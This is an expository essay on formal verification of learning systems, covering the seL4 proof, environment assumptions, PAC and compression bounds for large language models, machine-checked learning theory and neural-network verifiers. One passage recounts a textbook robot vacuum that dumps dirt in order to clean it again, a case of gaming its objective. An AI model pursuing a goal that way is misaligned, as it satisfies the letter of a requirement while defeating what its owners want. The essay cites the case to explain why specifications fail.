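# Why learning systems cannot yet be proved correct, and what probabilistic logic and probabilistic programming contribute

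## What a proof of correctness would have to say

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system satisfies a stated property, usually with a computer checking every step. Chip designers use it routinely, and programmers have applied it to device drivers, compilers and the core of an operating system. Learning systems are harder to verify because much of their behaviour comes from data. Their builders write a learning procedure, which then produces the part that recognises speech, steers a car or decides what a robot picks up. Nobody has yet proved that such a system will behave well in a real street or kitchen, partly because what the procedure produces is large and opaque. Another reason is that a proof needs a formal statement of what the system should do and a formal description of the world it acts in. For a kitchen, both draw on everyday knowledge that people have rarely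 written down in any formal language.

### A kernel with a proof

Testing runs a program on chosen inputs, whereas a proof of correctness covers every input. *seL4*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, illustrates the limits of testing with a one-line program that takes two whole numbers, x and y, and divides x by y if x is smaller, and y by x otherwise. The tests (4, 2) and (8, 16) execute every line and take both branches without error, but on (0, −1) and (−1, 0) the program divides by zero. A careful tester would find those two inputs here, but in a program of ten thousand lines nobody can be sure of having found every input that causes an error.

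A proof of correctness needs a model of the system and a specification. The model describes mathematically what the program does when it runs, and the specification states formally the property that the system must satisfy. The proof is a chain of logical steps showing that the model satisfies the specification.

The standard example of a successful proof is the one for seL4, a microkernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware, so a single bug in it can do arbitrary damage. A microkernel is a kernel cut down to the minimum. When Klein and colleagues first verified seL4, it had 8,700 lines of C code and 600 lines of assembly code. Their model was the C code together with a formal account of what C instructions do. Their specification was an abstract description of how the kernel should behave. The two were too different to connect in one step,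 so the team added an executable description that was more detailed than the specification. They then proved two refinements, first that the C code does only what the executable description allows, and second that the executable description does only what the specification allows. In the process they proved about 80 invariants, which are facts that stay true as the kernel runs, such as that no two of its objects overlap in memory.

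People had to find this proof, which the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL then checked. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) still names the labour of writing proofs by hand as the method's main disadvantage, and the pace of the seL4 work supports this. Proofcraft (2026), a company whose chief scientist is Klein, announced the proof of confidentiality for seL4 on AArch64, a 64-bit ARM design, in August 2026. It had announced functional correctness for the same design in April 2024.

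The seL4 project reports that no functional correctness defect has been found in the verified code in more than 15 years of testing and deployment since 2009. Over the same period, people found defects in kernel configurations that had no proof, and small defects in every class of unverified code on which the verified configurations depend. These counts are the project's own, but the comparison is within one code base, so the programmers' skill alone can hardly explain the difference.

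### Verified and still wrong

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, give the general form of a verification theorem for an agent, meaning a system that perceives and acts:

> If the environment satisfies φ, then the behaviour satisfies ψ.

Here φ is the environment assumption, a formal statement of what we assume about the world, and ψ is the specification. The theorem's guarantee depends entirely on φ, so a system with a flawless proof can still fail in two ways.

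φ may be false. For seL4 it is possible to read φ in full, because the project publishes it. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the hardware must work as documented, about 340 lines of ARM assembly code must be correct, and so must some 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel up. Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor must either be absent or behave themselves. One assumption, which matters only for the confidentiality proof, is known to be false: that the model of the hardware includes every channel through which information can leak. It leaves out timing. The theorem is true all the same, and a program could still learn a secret by measuring how long something takes.

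ψ may also be the wrong requirement. Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof*, by the researchers behind the original proof, warns that formal proofs establish exactly what you stated, "not necessarily what you mean or what you want". Russell and colleagues take an example from a textbook, in which a robot vacuum cleaner that can empty its own dust container is asked to clean up as much dirt as possible. Its best plan is to dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again, forever. The requirement should have been about how clean the floor is. Further proof would not catch the mistake, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check ψ against.

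The two failures can also combine, when a requirement that is harmless while φ holds becomes harmful once φ fails. seL4 is tractable because its φ is short and mostly concerns devices that engineers built to a written standard.

### Four things to prove about a learning system

The owner of a home robot that clears tables might require that, when a person is about to use a cup, the robot removes it with probability at most 1 in 1,000. The robot recognises cups and people with a trained network, a fixed function with learned weights. A learning algorithm, the procedure that turns data into a trained model, produced that network from labelled images before the robot left the factory. One could try to prove any of four things about this setup.

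1. *The code implements the algorithm.* ψ is a piece of mathematics, for example that the program really computes how the error changes when a weight changes. φ concerns the programming language and the machine, as it does for seL4.
2. *The algorithm learns.* ψ is a statistical claim: with high probability, the resulting model makes few mistakes on new images. φ requires, in the usual versions, that the new images come from the same source as the old ones.
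3. *The trained network has a property.* ψ might be that no change to a certain photograph below a certain size makes the network stop reporting a cup. φ is little more than the range of inputs considered.
4. *The deployed system behaves well in the world.* ψ is the owner's request, and φ has to describe households.

Researchers have proved statements of the first three kinds in limited cases. For code, the research agenda *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) cites Certigrad, a system for training models. Selsam and colleagues built it together with machine-checkable proofs, and it performed comparably to the widely used TensorFlow. For trained networks, the agenda cites Katz and colleagues, who adapted the simplex method from classical optimisation to prove or refute statements about one common type of network. For learning algorithms, there are theorems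 on how many examples suffice.

These results do not prove that the deployed robot will behave correctly. None of the other three theorems covers whether someone is still using a cup. Even if the code is correct, the error rate on new photographs is low and the network is stable under small changes to the image, the robot may still take the cup of someone who has turned away to wait for the kettle.

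Russell and colleagues described most of this problem in a 2015 article in *AI Magazine*, which was the basis of an open letter that drew more than 8,000 signatures. They saw the environment as the main difference from traditional software. An ordinary program is correct relative to a fixed and known model of a machine, while a robot works in surroundings that its designer knows only partially at best. Because the designer knows so little, it makes sense to let the robot learn, but learning makes verification even harder. The guarantees of statistical learning theory hold mostly for somewhat unrealistic settings, and even there they require prohibitively large samples. As with ordinary software, it is also necessary to prove that the code implements the algorithm.

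Russell and colleagues mentioned one way to avoid the problem of the environment, which is to prove only that the system acts correctly given the knowledge it has. The home robot would then be required not to remove a cup that it *believes* someone is about to use. It could meet this requirement even if its beliefs about people were badly wrong. The Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017) makes the similar, more general point that this approach puts a much heavier burden on the specification. Russell and colleagues placed more hope in building agents from separate modules, so that guarantees about the parts combine into a guarantee about the whole. However, they added that the field lacked the formal "algebra" for comparing such designs.

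A longer document from the same institute, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, repeats these passages almost word for word but adds that confidence in large AI systems may come from engineering standards instead of proofs. Or proof may be best in the long run but still too expensive for the leading teams when they are close to building superintelligence. In either case, the survey suggests, it would help to know which kinds of bug are the most dangerous, such as those that lie dormant in testing and appear only at larger scale.

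The part of the problem that concerns the environment remains. Two years later, the institute's landscape document called the verification of whole AI systems underexplored. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes proofs relative to a world model, a formal model of how a system's actions affect its surroundings. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that such models "remain challenging to construct".

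*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) explains that engineers who do not know the environment usually assume it can do anything within loose limits. A proof that covers more behaviour than can really occur is still valid, and this approach works well for device drivers. For a car in rush-hour traffic, it produces many counterexamples that would never happen, and it may be impossible even to list the variables that matter. In the kitchen, likewise, if φ allows people to do anything physically possible, somebody can decide to drink just as the robot's hand closes on the cup, and the only robots that pass are those that hardly ever touch cups. A useful φ has to exclude most of what people could do and keep what they might plausibly do, which requires a theory of how people behave.

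### What the sentence about the cup refers to

The owner's request looks modest. Written as a conditional probability, for a person p and a cup c, it is

P(the robot removes c | p is about to use c) ≤ 0.001.

The requirement refers to objects, but the designer does not know how many there will be, because guests bring their own cups and cups break. It also refers to persons, whom the robot has to tell apart from coats on chairs. Seshia and colleagues ask how to specify a module that distinguishes humans from other objects, and they have no answer. They advise specifying the whole system instead. For example, a car should keep a minimum distance from any object, and this requirement does not mention the network that detects objects. The advice works well when the requirement for the whole system is a measurable distance. It helps less here, because the requirement for the whole robot contains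 the words "about to use".

Those words refer to an intention, which no sensor measures. People infer intentions from cues such as a glance, a half-open box of tea or the time of day, using structured everyday knowledge that psychologists call an intuitive theory. *ARCHES* says that specifying safety for a whole society may require input from research on human cognition and on how to infer what people believe, and the cup example suggests that the same is true for a single kitchen.

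At twenty occasions a day, a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 permits about one wrongly removed cup every fifty days, which an owner may find acceptable. A formal requirement must also specify whether this probability is an average over all homes with such a robot or a limit for each home, which the English sentence leaves open. If it is an average and the homes are equally busy, the requirement is met even if the robot fails every time in one home out of a thousand and never in the others. Requiring the limit in each home separately rules this out but is much harder to prove.

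A verified robot could easily be wrong in either way here. Suppose φ includes the assumption that a person who is about to use a cup looks at it or reaches for it. The person waiting for the kettle does neither, so φ is false. ψ is too weak, because a robot that never leaves its charging dock satisfies it, and so does one that locks every cup away at night, when nobody is about to use one. A sensible specification would need a second clause about leaving cups where people will want them, which would also bring in people's intentions for the next day.

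### Logics for writing it down

Before anyone can prove the sentence, it has to be written in a language with exact rules. The simplest candidate is propositional logic, which takes whole statements, each true or false, and joins them with "and", "or", "not" and "if … then". "Ana is about to use the blue cup" and "the robot removes the blue cup" are two such statements. Propositional logic cannot refer separately to the people and cups in a statement, so a rule for all people and all cups has to be written out for each pair. Three people and eight cups require 24 rules, and a ninth cup requires three more.

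First-order logic describes objects, their properties and their relations, using "for all" and "there exists". One rule replaces the list and also covers cups that nobody has bought yet: for all persons p and all cups c, if p is about to use c, then the robot does not remove c.

Proof rules for either logic should be sound, meaning that whatever they derive is true in every situation where the premises are true. From the rule just given and the premise that Ana is about to use the blue cup, sound proof rules allow the conclusion that the robot does not remove the blue cup. They do not allow the conclusion that it leaves the red cup alone, because that does not follow from the premises. Soundness does not guarantee a true conclusion if a premise is false, which is the same failure as with φ.

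The two logics differ in decidability. A type of question is decidable if some algorithm always halts with the right answer. Whether one propositional statement follows from others is decidable, because a computer can try every combination of true and false. This can be slow, since thirty basic statements about cups already give more than a billion combinations. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no such algorithm exists for first-order logic. If a conclusion follows from the premises, a systematic search will eventually find a proof, but if it does not follow, the search may run for ever. First-order logic is undecidable even with a single relation between two things, such as "p is about to use c". A designer who knew that a kitchen would only ever contain eight cups and three people could go back to the list of 24 statements and to decidable questions, but a robot for sale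 has to work in kitchens its designer has never seen.

This is a reason to prefer less expressive languages. Seshia and colleagues want the system, the environment and the property all stated in formalisms that ideally have an efficient decision procedure. The seL4 team instead used higher-order logic, which is more expressive than first-order logic and no more decidable. This worked because people found the proof and the computer only had to check it. Checking a finished proof always terminates, however expressive the logic.

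Propositional and first-order logic have no built-in way to say that a statement has a probability of at most 1 in 1,000. The one-line rule about persons and cups forbids every wrong removal, and a robot that has to guess what people intend will eventually break it.

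## Proofs about the learning algorithm and its code

A learning algorithm works from a finite sample, so it can normally guarantee only that its model will probably be right about most new cases. Leslie Valiant made this guarantee precise in 1984, in a definition now called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The user chooses ε, the highest acceptable error rate on new examples, and δ, the acceptable risk that an unrepresentative training sample will push the model's error above ε. An algorithm PAC-learns a class of models if, for every choice of ε and δ, some number of examples is enough to bring the error down to ε with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever distribution the examples come from.

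### How many examples are enough

In the easiest case, the class of models, H, is finite and contains a model that makes no errors. The algorithm can then return any model in H that gets all m training examples right, but a bad model could do so by luck.

Take a model whose true error rate is above ε. It gets one random example right with probability below 1 − ε, and m independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). H contains at most |H| bad models, so the probability that any of them gets through is at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this to be no more than δ and solving for m gives

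m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

A network with one million 8-bit weights takes eight million bits to write down, so H has 2^8,000,000 members and ln|H| is about 5.55 million. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the formula gives a sample size of about 555 million examples, almost all of them due to the size of the class. Lowering δ from one in a thousand to one in a million adds only 691 examples.

An engineer who already has a trained network can do something much simpler, which is to test it on n fresh examples that played no part in training. Only one model is then in question, so |H| is 1 and its logarithm disappears. If the network makes no errors on the test, the requirement is

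n ≥ ln(1/δ)/ε,

or 691 examples for the same ε and δ. For the home robot that may wrongly remove a cup at most once in 1,000 occasions, the same confidence takes 6,908 occasions without a mistake. At twenty a day, that is almost a year in one household.

The held-out test gives a much tighter bound on error, but the PAC theorem applies before training, covers whichever model the algorithm returns, and leaves all the labelled data free for training.

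### What an error rate leaves out

Both calculations assume, as their φ, that the examples are drawn independently from the distribution that the system will meet in use. This assumption easily fails in a kitchen. A year in one home provides 7,000 occasions, but far fewer independent ones, because the same three people make the same tea every morning. Passing there is weak evidence that a robot will work in the flat next door, and a new flatmate can invalidate the result even at home.

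The error rate is also an average, so a low rate can hide complete failure on a small group of images. A network with an error rate of 1 per cent may fail on every glass cup if glass cups make up 1 per cent of the images. Neither bound limits the error in the worst case.

Finally, both bounds count errors against labels, which may be wrong. Annotators who judged from still photographs whether each person was about to use a cup would probably answer no for the person waiting for the kettle. A network that reproduced all their labels, including the mistaken ones, would have an error rate of zero, and more data of the same kind would not correct the mistakes.

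### Bounds for large networks

If no model in the class is perfect, the guarantee requires more data. It then limits how far the error on new data can exceed the training error, and this limit shrinks only as the inverse square root of the sample size. For the million-weight network, a limit of one percentage point requires about 28 billion examples. For years, such bounds were vacuous for networks of useful size, meaning they guaranteed nothing better than random guessing.

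Progress came from counting bits in a different way. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, start from a classic inequality. For errors between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new data ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m].

The analyst gives each possible model h a weight P(h) before seeing the data, and the weights add up to at most 1. If each model gets weight 1/|H|, ln(1/P(h)) is ln|H|, as before. If each additional bit in a model's compressed file halves its weight, ln(1/P(h)) is about 0.69 times the length of that file in bits, plus a small overhead. A network with billions of parameters can therefore have a useful bound if it fits its data well and compresses to a short file. These compression bounds belong to a family called PAC-Bayes.

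According to *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025), Dziugaite and Roy obtained a non-vacuous bound in 2017 for a three-layer network that reads handwritten digits and draws its weights at random each time it runs. The first bounds for language models treated each document as one example, which left so few examples that only severely compressed models had non-vacuous bounds, and these models produced ungrammatical text. Lotfi and colleagues instead treated each token, or word piece, that a language model predicts as an example. Tokens in a text depend on each other, so the team used an inequality that allows each step in a sequence to depend on earlier steps, rather than assuming independence.

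LLaMA2-7B, a model with seven billion weights, provably picks the wrong next token at most 47.50 per cent of the time on a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens. Random guessing is wrong 99.99 per cent of the time. The bound for the 70-billion-weight version is higher, at 58.26 per cent, because its longer compressed file raises the bound by more than its better predictions lower it.

The bound averages over contexts that occur in the dataset, with only the next token drawn afresh, so it does not cover new contexts. It applies to a version of the model with each weight reduced to two bits, and *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* points out that it need not hold for the original model.

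Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened the token-level inequality by accounting for how much the loss varies. In their typical case, the loss on new data exceeds the training loss by at most about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The training loss is around 2 nats per token, and guessing would give about 11. Across the Pythia family of open models, the bound was tighter for larger models. The researchers concede that a bound on next-token loss over natural text may matter less than a bound on the quality of what a model writes.

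Newer bounds are not always tighter. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports a bound of 14.84 bits per token for GPT-2 Small, compared with 15.62 for random guessing. Lotfi and colleagues had already obtained a bound of 7.61 for a model of that size, although the two methods differ too much for an exact comparison.

The most useful recent bounds concern fine-tuning, in which a developer adapts an existing base model to a task. Only the change to the base model has to be compressed, and that change can be very small. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) trained a four-billion-weight model by rewarding it for correct answers, which a program could check. They first trained a large adaptation on the task, then trained a much smaller one to imitate it and rounded the smaller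 one's numbers to five levels. The theorem still applies because its penalty depends only on the length of the final description, not on how that description was found. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 per cent above that of the base model and within 6 to 11 per cent of what the small adaptation achieved.

*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) applies the idea to models that classify another model's responses as safe or unsafe. In one configuration, an adaptation of the eight-billion-weight Llama Guard takes 80 bits, with 64 for the weights and 16 for a scale that all layers share. Under the simple formula for a perfect hypothesis, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, a class of 80-bit descriptions would need about 6,200 examples, compared with 555 million for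 the million-weight network. Across five judge models and four benchmarks, the adaptation's size affected the tightness of the bound more than the base model's size did.

These bounds avoid the penalty for a large hypothesis class, but they keep the other assumptions. Lamb and colleagues certify a judge for one fixed generator, with the same weights, system prompt and distribution of users' prompts, and anyone who changes the certified distribution has to recompute the certificate. The base model must also be independent of the examples used for the bound, which it is not if those examples were in its pretraining data. Zhu and colleagues state that their bounds do not hold in a new domain without labelled data from that domain. With such data, the compression term drops out, leaving an ordinary held-out test.

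### Infinite classes and the axioms of set theory

The formula with |H| does not apply to infinite classes, but some of them are easy to learn. A decision stump is a rule with one threshold, such as "yes if the number is at most t", and there are infinitely many possible thresholds. The algorithm can set t to the largest number labeled "yes" in the sample. About 690 examples then suffice for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001.

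The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class of models for yes-or-no questions is the largest number of inputs that the models can label in every possible way. For these stumps it is 1, because no threshold labels the larger of two numbers "yes" and the smaller "no". The fundamental theorem of statistical learning states that, under some technical conditions, such a class is PAC-learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite.

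*Learnability Can Be Undecidable* (Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues, 2019) showed that no similar test can cover every kind of learning problem. In the paper's problem, an unknown distribution puts all its probability on finitely many points between 0 and 1. The learner sees a sample of fixed size and must name a finite set of points that captures most of the probability. Naming only the sampled points is not enough, because the distribution may be spread over far more points than the sample contains.

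A successful learner exists if only finitely many sizes of infinity lie between the whole numbers and the real numbers, and otherwise none does. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen had shown that the standard axioms of set theory do not settle questions of this type, so the axioms do not settle whether the problem is learnable either.

This matters very little for practical systems, where the difficulty is getting enough of the right data. The "learner" in the result can be any mathematical function, even one that no computer could run. The problem also depends on real numbers with infinitely many digits. A camera delivers and a network stores only a finite number of bits, so every class that a robot could use is finite and the elementary bound applies to it. Yes-or-no classification is also unaffected, because there the VC dimension determines whether a class can be learned.

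### What computers have checked

All the theorems so far are proofs on paper about idealised algorithms. Some machine-checked work deals with the code that trains models, and some with the theory of why training works.

In 2017, Selsam and colleagues published Certigrad, a program for training models, with a proof about its code. Training adjusts each weight according to the gradient, which describes how the error changes when the weights change. When a model makes random choices, the program can only estimate the gradient from samples. Selsam and colleagues used the proof assistant Lean to prove that Certigrad's estimates are right on average. They assumed a number of standard mathematical facts without proving them, trusted an external library for the matrix arithmetic, and reasoned about exact real numbers although the program runs on rounded ones. They did not prove that training reaches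 a good model or that the model does well on new data.

*Verification of ML Systems via Reparameterization* (Tristan, Tassarotti and colleagues, 2020) describes a translator that turns programs with random choices into pure functions, which a proof assistant such as Lean can handle. A pure function always gives the same output for the same input, unlike a program that draws random numbers. Earlier work represented random programs by nested integrals, which Lean cannot simplify by running them. The translated function instead takes as input a list of random numbers between 0 and 1, drawn in advance. The statement "X is true with probability θ" becomes a rule that compares θ with one number on the list. Lean can run this function, and the proofs look more like those on paper.

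They used it to prove that decision stumps are PAC-learnable when the examples are independent and some stump labels them all correctly. They also proved that the program for a model in a statistical test for discrimination meets the requirement that one group's rate of favourable outcomes be at least 0.8 times the majority group's. Both theorems are about the translated function, so a user also has to trust the translator.

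The proof for stumps fills a few lines in a textbook, but the team found errors and many omissions in several published versions. None of the errors made the theorem false. A common version begins by marking off a region next to the threshold that has probability exactly ε. Such a region may not exist if the data take only discrete values, such as weights in whole grams. Another gap concerns measurability. Probability theory cannot assign a probability to every set of outcomes, so a complete proof must show that the set of samples on which the learner does badly has one. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) notes that textbooks often assume measurability without proving it. Tassarotti and colleagues published a full account of the stump proof in 2021.

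The newer Lean projects cover much more theory. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* contains bounds based on how well a class of models can fit random noise, and these apply to infinite classes. *AI4SLT* (2026) covers empirical processes, the mathematics of how sample averages behave for a whole class of functions at once. The fundamental theorem now has a Lean formalisation too, which *Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning* (2026) cites. That paper is about measurability, and its own results passed a checking tool that the Lean community uses for formalisations written with AI help.

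*Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning* (2026) shows how precisely a machine-checked paper can state its debts. It deals with problems that have many possible labels, and its main bound is

error ≤ L + 12√(LΓ) + 20Γ,

where L is the error of a comparison model in the class and Γ measures the complexity of the class relative to the sample. If some model is perfect, L is zero and only the last term remains. About 4,500 lines of Lean cover this bound and a matching lower bound. The lower bound takes one lemma from outside as an assumption, which asserts that a certain combinatorial object exists, and the authors added one extension of the results too late for the formalisation to cover it.

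In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. In CertRL (2020), Vajjha and colleagues used the proof assistant Coq to prove that two classic procedures for finding the best policy converge. One of them, value iteration, repeatedly updates an estimate of the future reward from each state, and each round multiplies the largest possible error by a discount factor below 1. With a factor of 0.9, a hundred rounds shrink that error to less than a thirty-thousandth of its original size. Both procedures require a finite set of states and a complete table of the probabilities of each action's outcomes. For the kitchen robot, this would mean assuming a full statistical description of human behavior from the start.

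Q-learning needs no such table because it learns from experience. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) proves in Lean that Q-learning converges with probability 1. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states, that the learning steps shrink at a suitable rate, and that the learner keeps returning to every state and action. Because the result holds only in the limit of endless experience, an owner cannot use it to predict how good the robot will be after a month, or how many cups it will take while learning.

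### A forecast from 2015

One participant in a 2015 online discussion predicted that formally verifying learning systems up to PAC-style error bounds "should be quite doable", because PAC learning was already the foundation of the field. Another replied that machine learning had many mostly independent foundations.

The optimist was largely right about the mathematics, if the forecast allowed for a decade of work. A proof assistant has checked the fundamental theorem, and non-vacuous bounds exist for models with billions of weights. But none of the projects above combines the parts into one machine-checked theorem that connects a program to an error bound for a network of useful size.

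That theorem may be easier to prove than it seems, because compression bounds hold for any model, however it was found. A bug in the training code could produce a bad model but could not make its bound false. One would only have to verify the short calculation of the bound, the program that measures the training error, and the program that rebuilds the model from its compressed file. This seems much easier than verifying a whole training system in the manner of Certigrad. However, the theorem would still assume that the examples are independent draws from the distribution the model meets in use, and a proof assistant cannot check that assumption for a real setting such as a kitchen.

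### The case for exact learning

*Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) argues that error bounds are the wrong goal even when they hold. On its account, a system that reasons deductively must be right on every valid input, since one false step ruins a conclusion. The paper proposes aiming for exact learning, a criterion from Dana Angluin's work in the 1980s that requires the learner to find exactly the correct rule. This amounts to low error under every possible distribution of inputs.

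The two goals can require vastly different numbers of examples. Suppose the inputs are strings of d bits, and the true rule is either "always no" or "yes for the string of all zeros, otherwise no". A learner that sees random strings cannot tell these rules apart until the all-zero string appears, which takes on the order of 2^d examples. Getting the average error below 1/d takes only about d² examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. For d = 100, that is about 10^30 examples to tell the rules apart and about ten thousand to get the average error below 1/100.

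The example looks contrived because one answer almost never occurs, so György and colleagues give another. They split the string into two numbers and compare two rules. Under the first, the answer is yes if the left number is larger than the right, and under the second, it is yes if the left number is at least as large. Yes and no each come up about half the time under both rules, but telling the rules apart takes about 2^(d/2) random examples because they differ only when the numbers are equal. Standard networks trained by gradient descent need this many examples to learn even the "at least as large" rule alone, because their symmetries don't favor it over close variants.

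If the examples are well chosen, however, a learner that draws the boundary as far as possible from all the examples needs at most 2d + 2 of them to learn any rule of this linear kind exactly. Teaching the steps of a procedure also helps. György and colleagues trained a small language model on logic puzzles with the reasoning written out, and its accuracy on puzzles from a different generator was 0.999, still short of exact. Without the written reasoning, it did far worse on those puzzles.

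György and colleagues accept that newer models, trained in the ordinary way, often fix the failures that people report, and that this may eventually be enough for practical purposes. But they argue that rare errors become a safety problem once systems have more power to act. The mathematics supports their point that a score on random tests, however high, is not evidence that a system has learned the exact rule, and this holds regardless of how good current models are.

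Their argument covers only part of the robot. They restrict it to problems where clear rules determine the right answer. They say that success on all inputs is impossible in general when only data define the right answer, as in image recognition. Judging whether someone is about to use a cup is a problem of this second kind. The owner's specification also allows one mistake in 1,000, so it doesn't require exactness. Exactness would make more sense for the steps after recognition, such as applying the rule about persons and cups to every person and cup in view.

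It is also hard to confirm that a trained network is correct on every input. Testing every possible input to a network that compares two 32-bit numbers would take about 18 billion billion runs. György and colleagues suggest formally verifying the trained network instead.

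## Proofs about the trained network

To prove something about a trained network, a verifier can work from the weights alone, whatever data or training code produced them.

The user gives the verifier a set of inputs and a condition on the output. The verifier searches for a proof that every input in the set meets the condition, or for a counterexample. For the home robot, the set might contain every image that differs from a certain photograph by at most 2 of the 255 brightness steps in each colour value, and the condition might be that "cup" gets the highest score. This kind of property is called local robustness. Testing cannot prove it, because more than 10^3,757 images lie within two steps of even a 56-by-32-pixel photograph.

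### A network with two units

Most of the networks that people verify consist of weighted sums and ReLU units. A ReLU unit passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so relu(z) is the larger of z and 0. Two such units are enough to show how the main methods work:

y = relu(x) − relu(x − 0.5), for x between 0 and 1.

Suppose we want to prove that y is at most 0.6. This is true because y rises with x until both reach 0.5, then stays at 0.5.

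Interval arithmetic, the method that takes the least computation, computes with ranges instead of single numbers. The first unit's output lies between 0 and 1. The second unit's input lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so its output lies between 0 and 0.5. Subtracting the second range from the first puts y between −0.5 and 1. That range is correct but too wide to prove the property, because interval arithmetic doesn't account for both units receiving the same x. For y to be 1, x would have to be 1 in the first unit and at most 0.5 in the second.

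Linear bounds take this into account. The first unit always receives a number that is zero or more, so its output is simply x. The second unit's graph has a bend, and the method encloses it between two straight lines. The upper line is 0.5x. The lower line can be a(x − 0.5) for any slope a between 0 and 1. Therefore

0.5x ≤ y ≤ x − a(x − 0.5).

With a = 0, the upper bound is x, which can be as large as 1, so this choice doesn't help. With a = 1, the upper bound is 0.5, which proves the property. Because the slope can decide whether the proof succeeds, good verifiers search for the best slopes automatically.

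The third method, branch and bound, splits the problem into cases. If x is at most 0.5, the second unit is off and y = x, which lies between 0 and 0.5. If x is at least 0.5, both units are on and y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. In both cases y lies between 0 and 0.5, which again proves the property. The second case requires simplifying the expression for y, because interval arithmetic alone would still give a range of 0 to 1.

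In a larger network, the straight lines leave a gap at every bend, and the gaps add up from layer to layer. A typical verifier therefore first looks for a counterexample by repeatedly changing the input in the direction that brings the output closest to a violation. If it finds none, it computes linear bounds. Where the bounds are too loose, it splits the set of inputs or fixes one unit as on or off, then computes the bounds again for each part. This method is called branch and bound. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tools in the field's annual competition combine linear bounds with branch and bound and run on graphics processors.

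### Why the cases multiply

A unit is undecided if its input can be either positive or negative within the set. The example has one undecided unit, so it has two cases. With k undecided units there can be 2^k cases, just as k statements in propositional logic have 2^k combinations of true and false. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this growth as the obstacle for general-purpose solvers, which handle the weighted sums easily.

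No known method avoids the growth in every case. *Reluplex* (2017), by Katz, Barrett and colleagues, proves that the verification problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every correct "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check quickly. Here the question is whether a counterexample exists, and the counterexample is the evidence. An NP-complete problem is as hard as any in NP, and no known algorithm solves every instance of one in time that grows only polynomially with its size.

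The hardness comes from the fact that a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. Suppose the puzzle asks for truth values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". Write true as 1 and false as 0. Then

relu(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

is 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. Add up one such unit for each clause, and the sum is 0 exactly when the truth values solve the puzzle. A few more units can exclude inputs strictly between 0 and 1. A verifier that could always tell quickly whether the sum can be 0 could therefore solve every puzzle of this kind quickly, and these puzzles are themselves NP-complete.

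The competition uses networks built in this way to catch faulty verifiers, because the designers know the right answers in advance. The 2026 set has 100 puzzles with up to 100 variables each, and half of them have a solution. Four tools got all 100 right. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many useful questions are much easier. The problem is also decidable, unlike first-order logic.

### Aircraft that must not collide

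Katz and colleagues tried Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype has 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU units and about 13,000 weights. Each network takes five inputs that describe an encounter: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Its five outputs are scores for the possible advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn, and the advice with the lowest score is chosen. One property requires that "clear of conflict" never be chosen when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. An engineer can write this condition as ranges for the five inputs because each input measures something that matters for a collision.

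Three hundred ReLU units allow about 2 × 10^90 combinations of on and off. As *DeepSafe* (2017) explains, Reluplex solves the linear constraints first and deals with the ReLU units only as needed, so it can often ignore many of them. It could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods, but some of the original checks still took days, and some never finished.

In 2026, three tools settled all 186 questions in the competition's ACAS Xu set within the limit of 116 seconds per question. They proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, often needed about two seconds. Graphics processors account for some of this progress, but the algorithms have also changed a great deal since Reluplex.

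### The competition in 2026

The main track had 3,373 questions about 467 networks. The table gives the results that Ladner and colleagues report for α,β-CROWN on some of the question sets.

| Question set | Weights per network | Property | Questions | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Suitable advice over ranges of sensor values | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| safeNLP | 4,000 | Same class for a sentence and its rewordings | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |
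| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | Same label after small pixel changes | 200 | 139 | 38 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | Same label after small pixel changes | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | Same label after small pixel changes | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label after small pixel changes | 200 | 123 | 0 |

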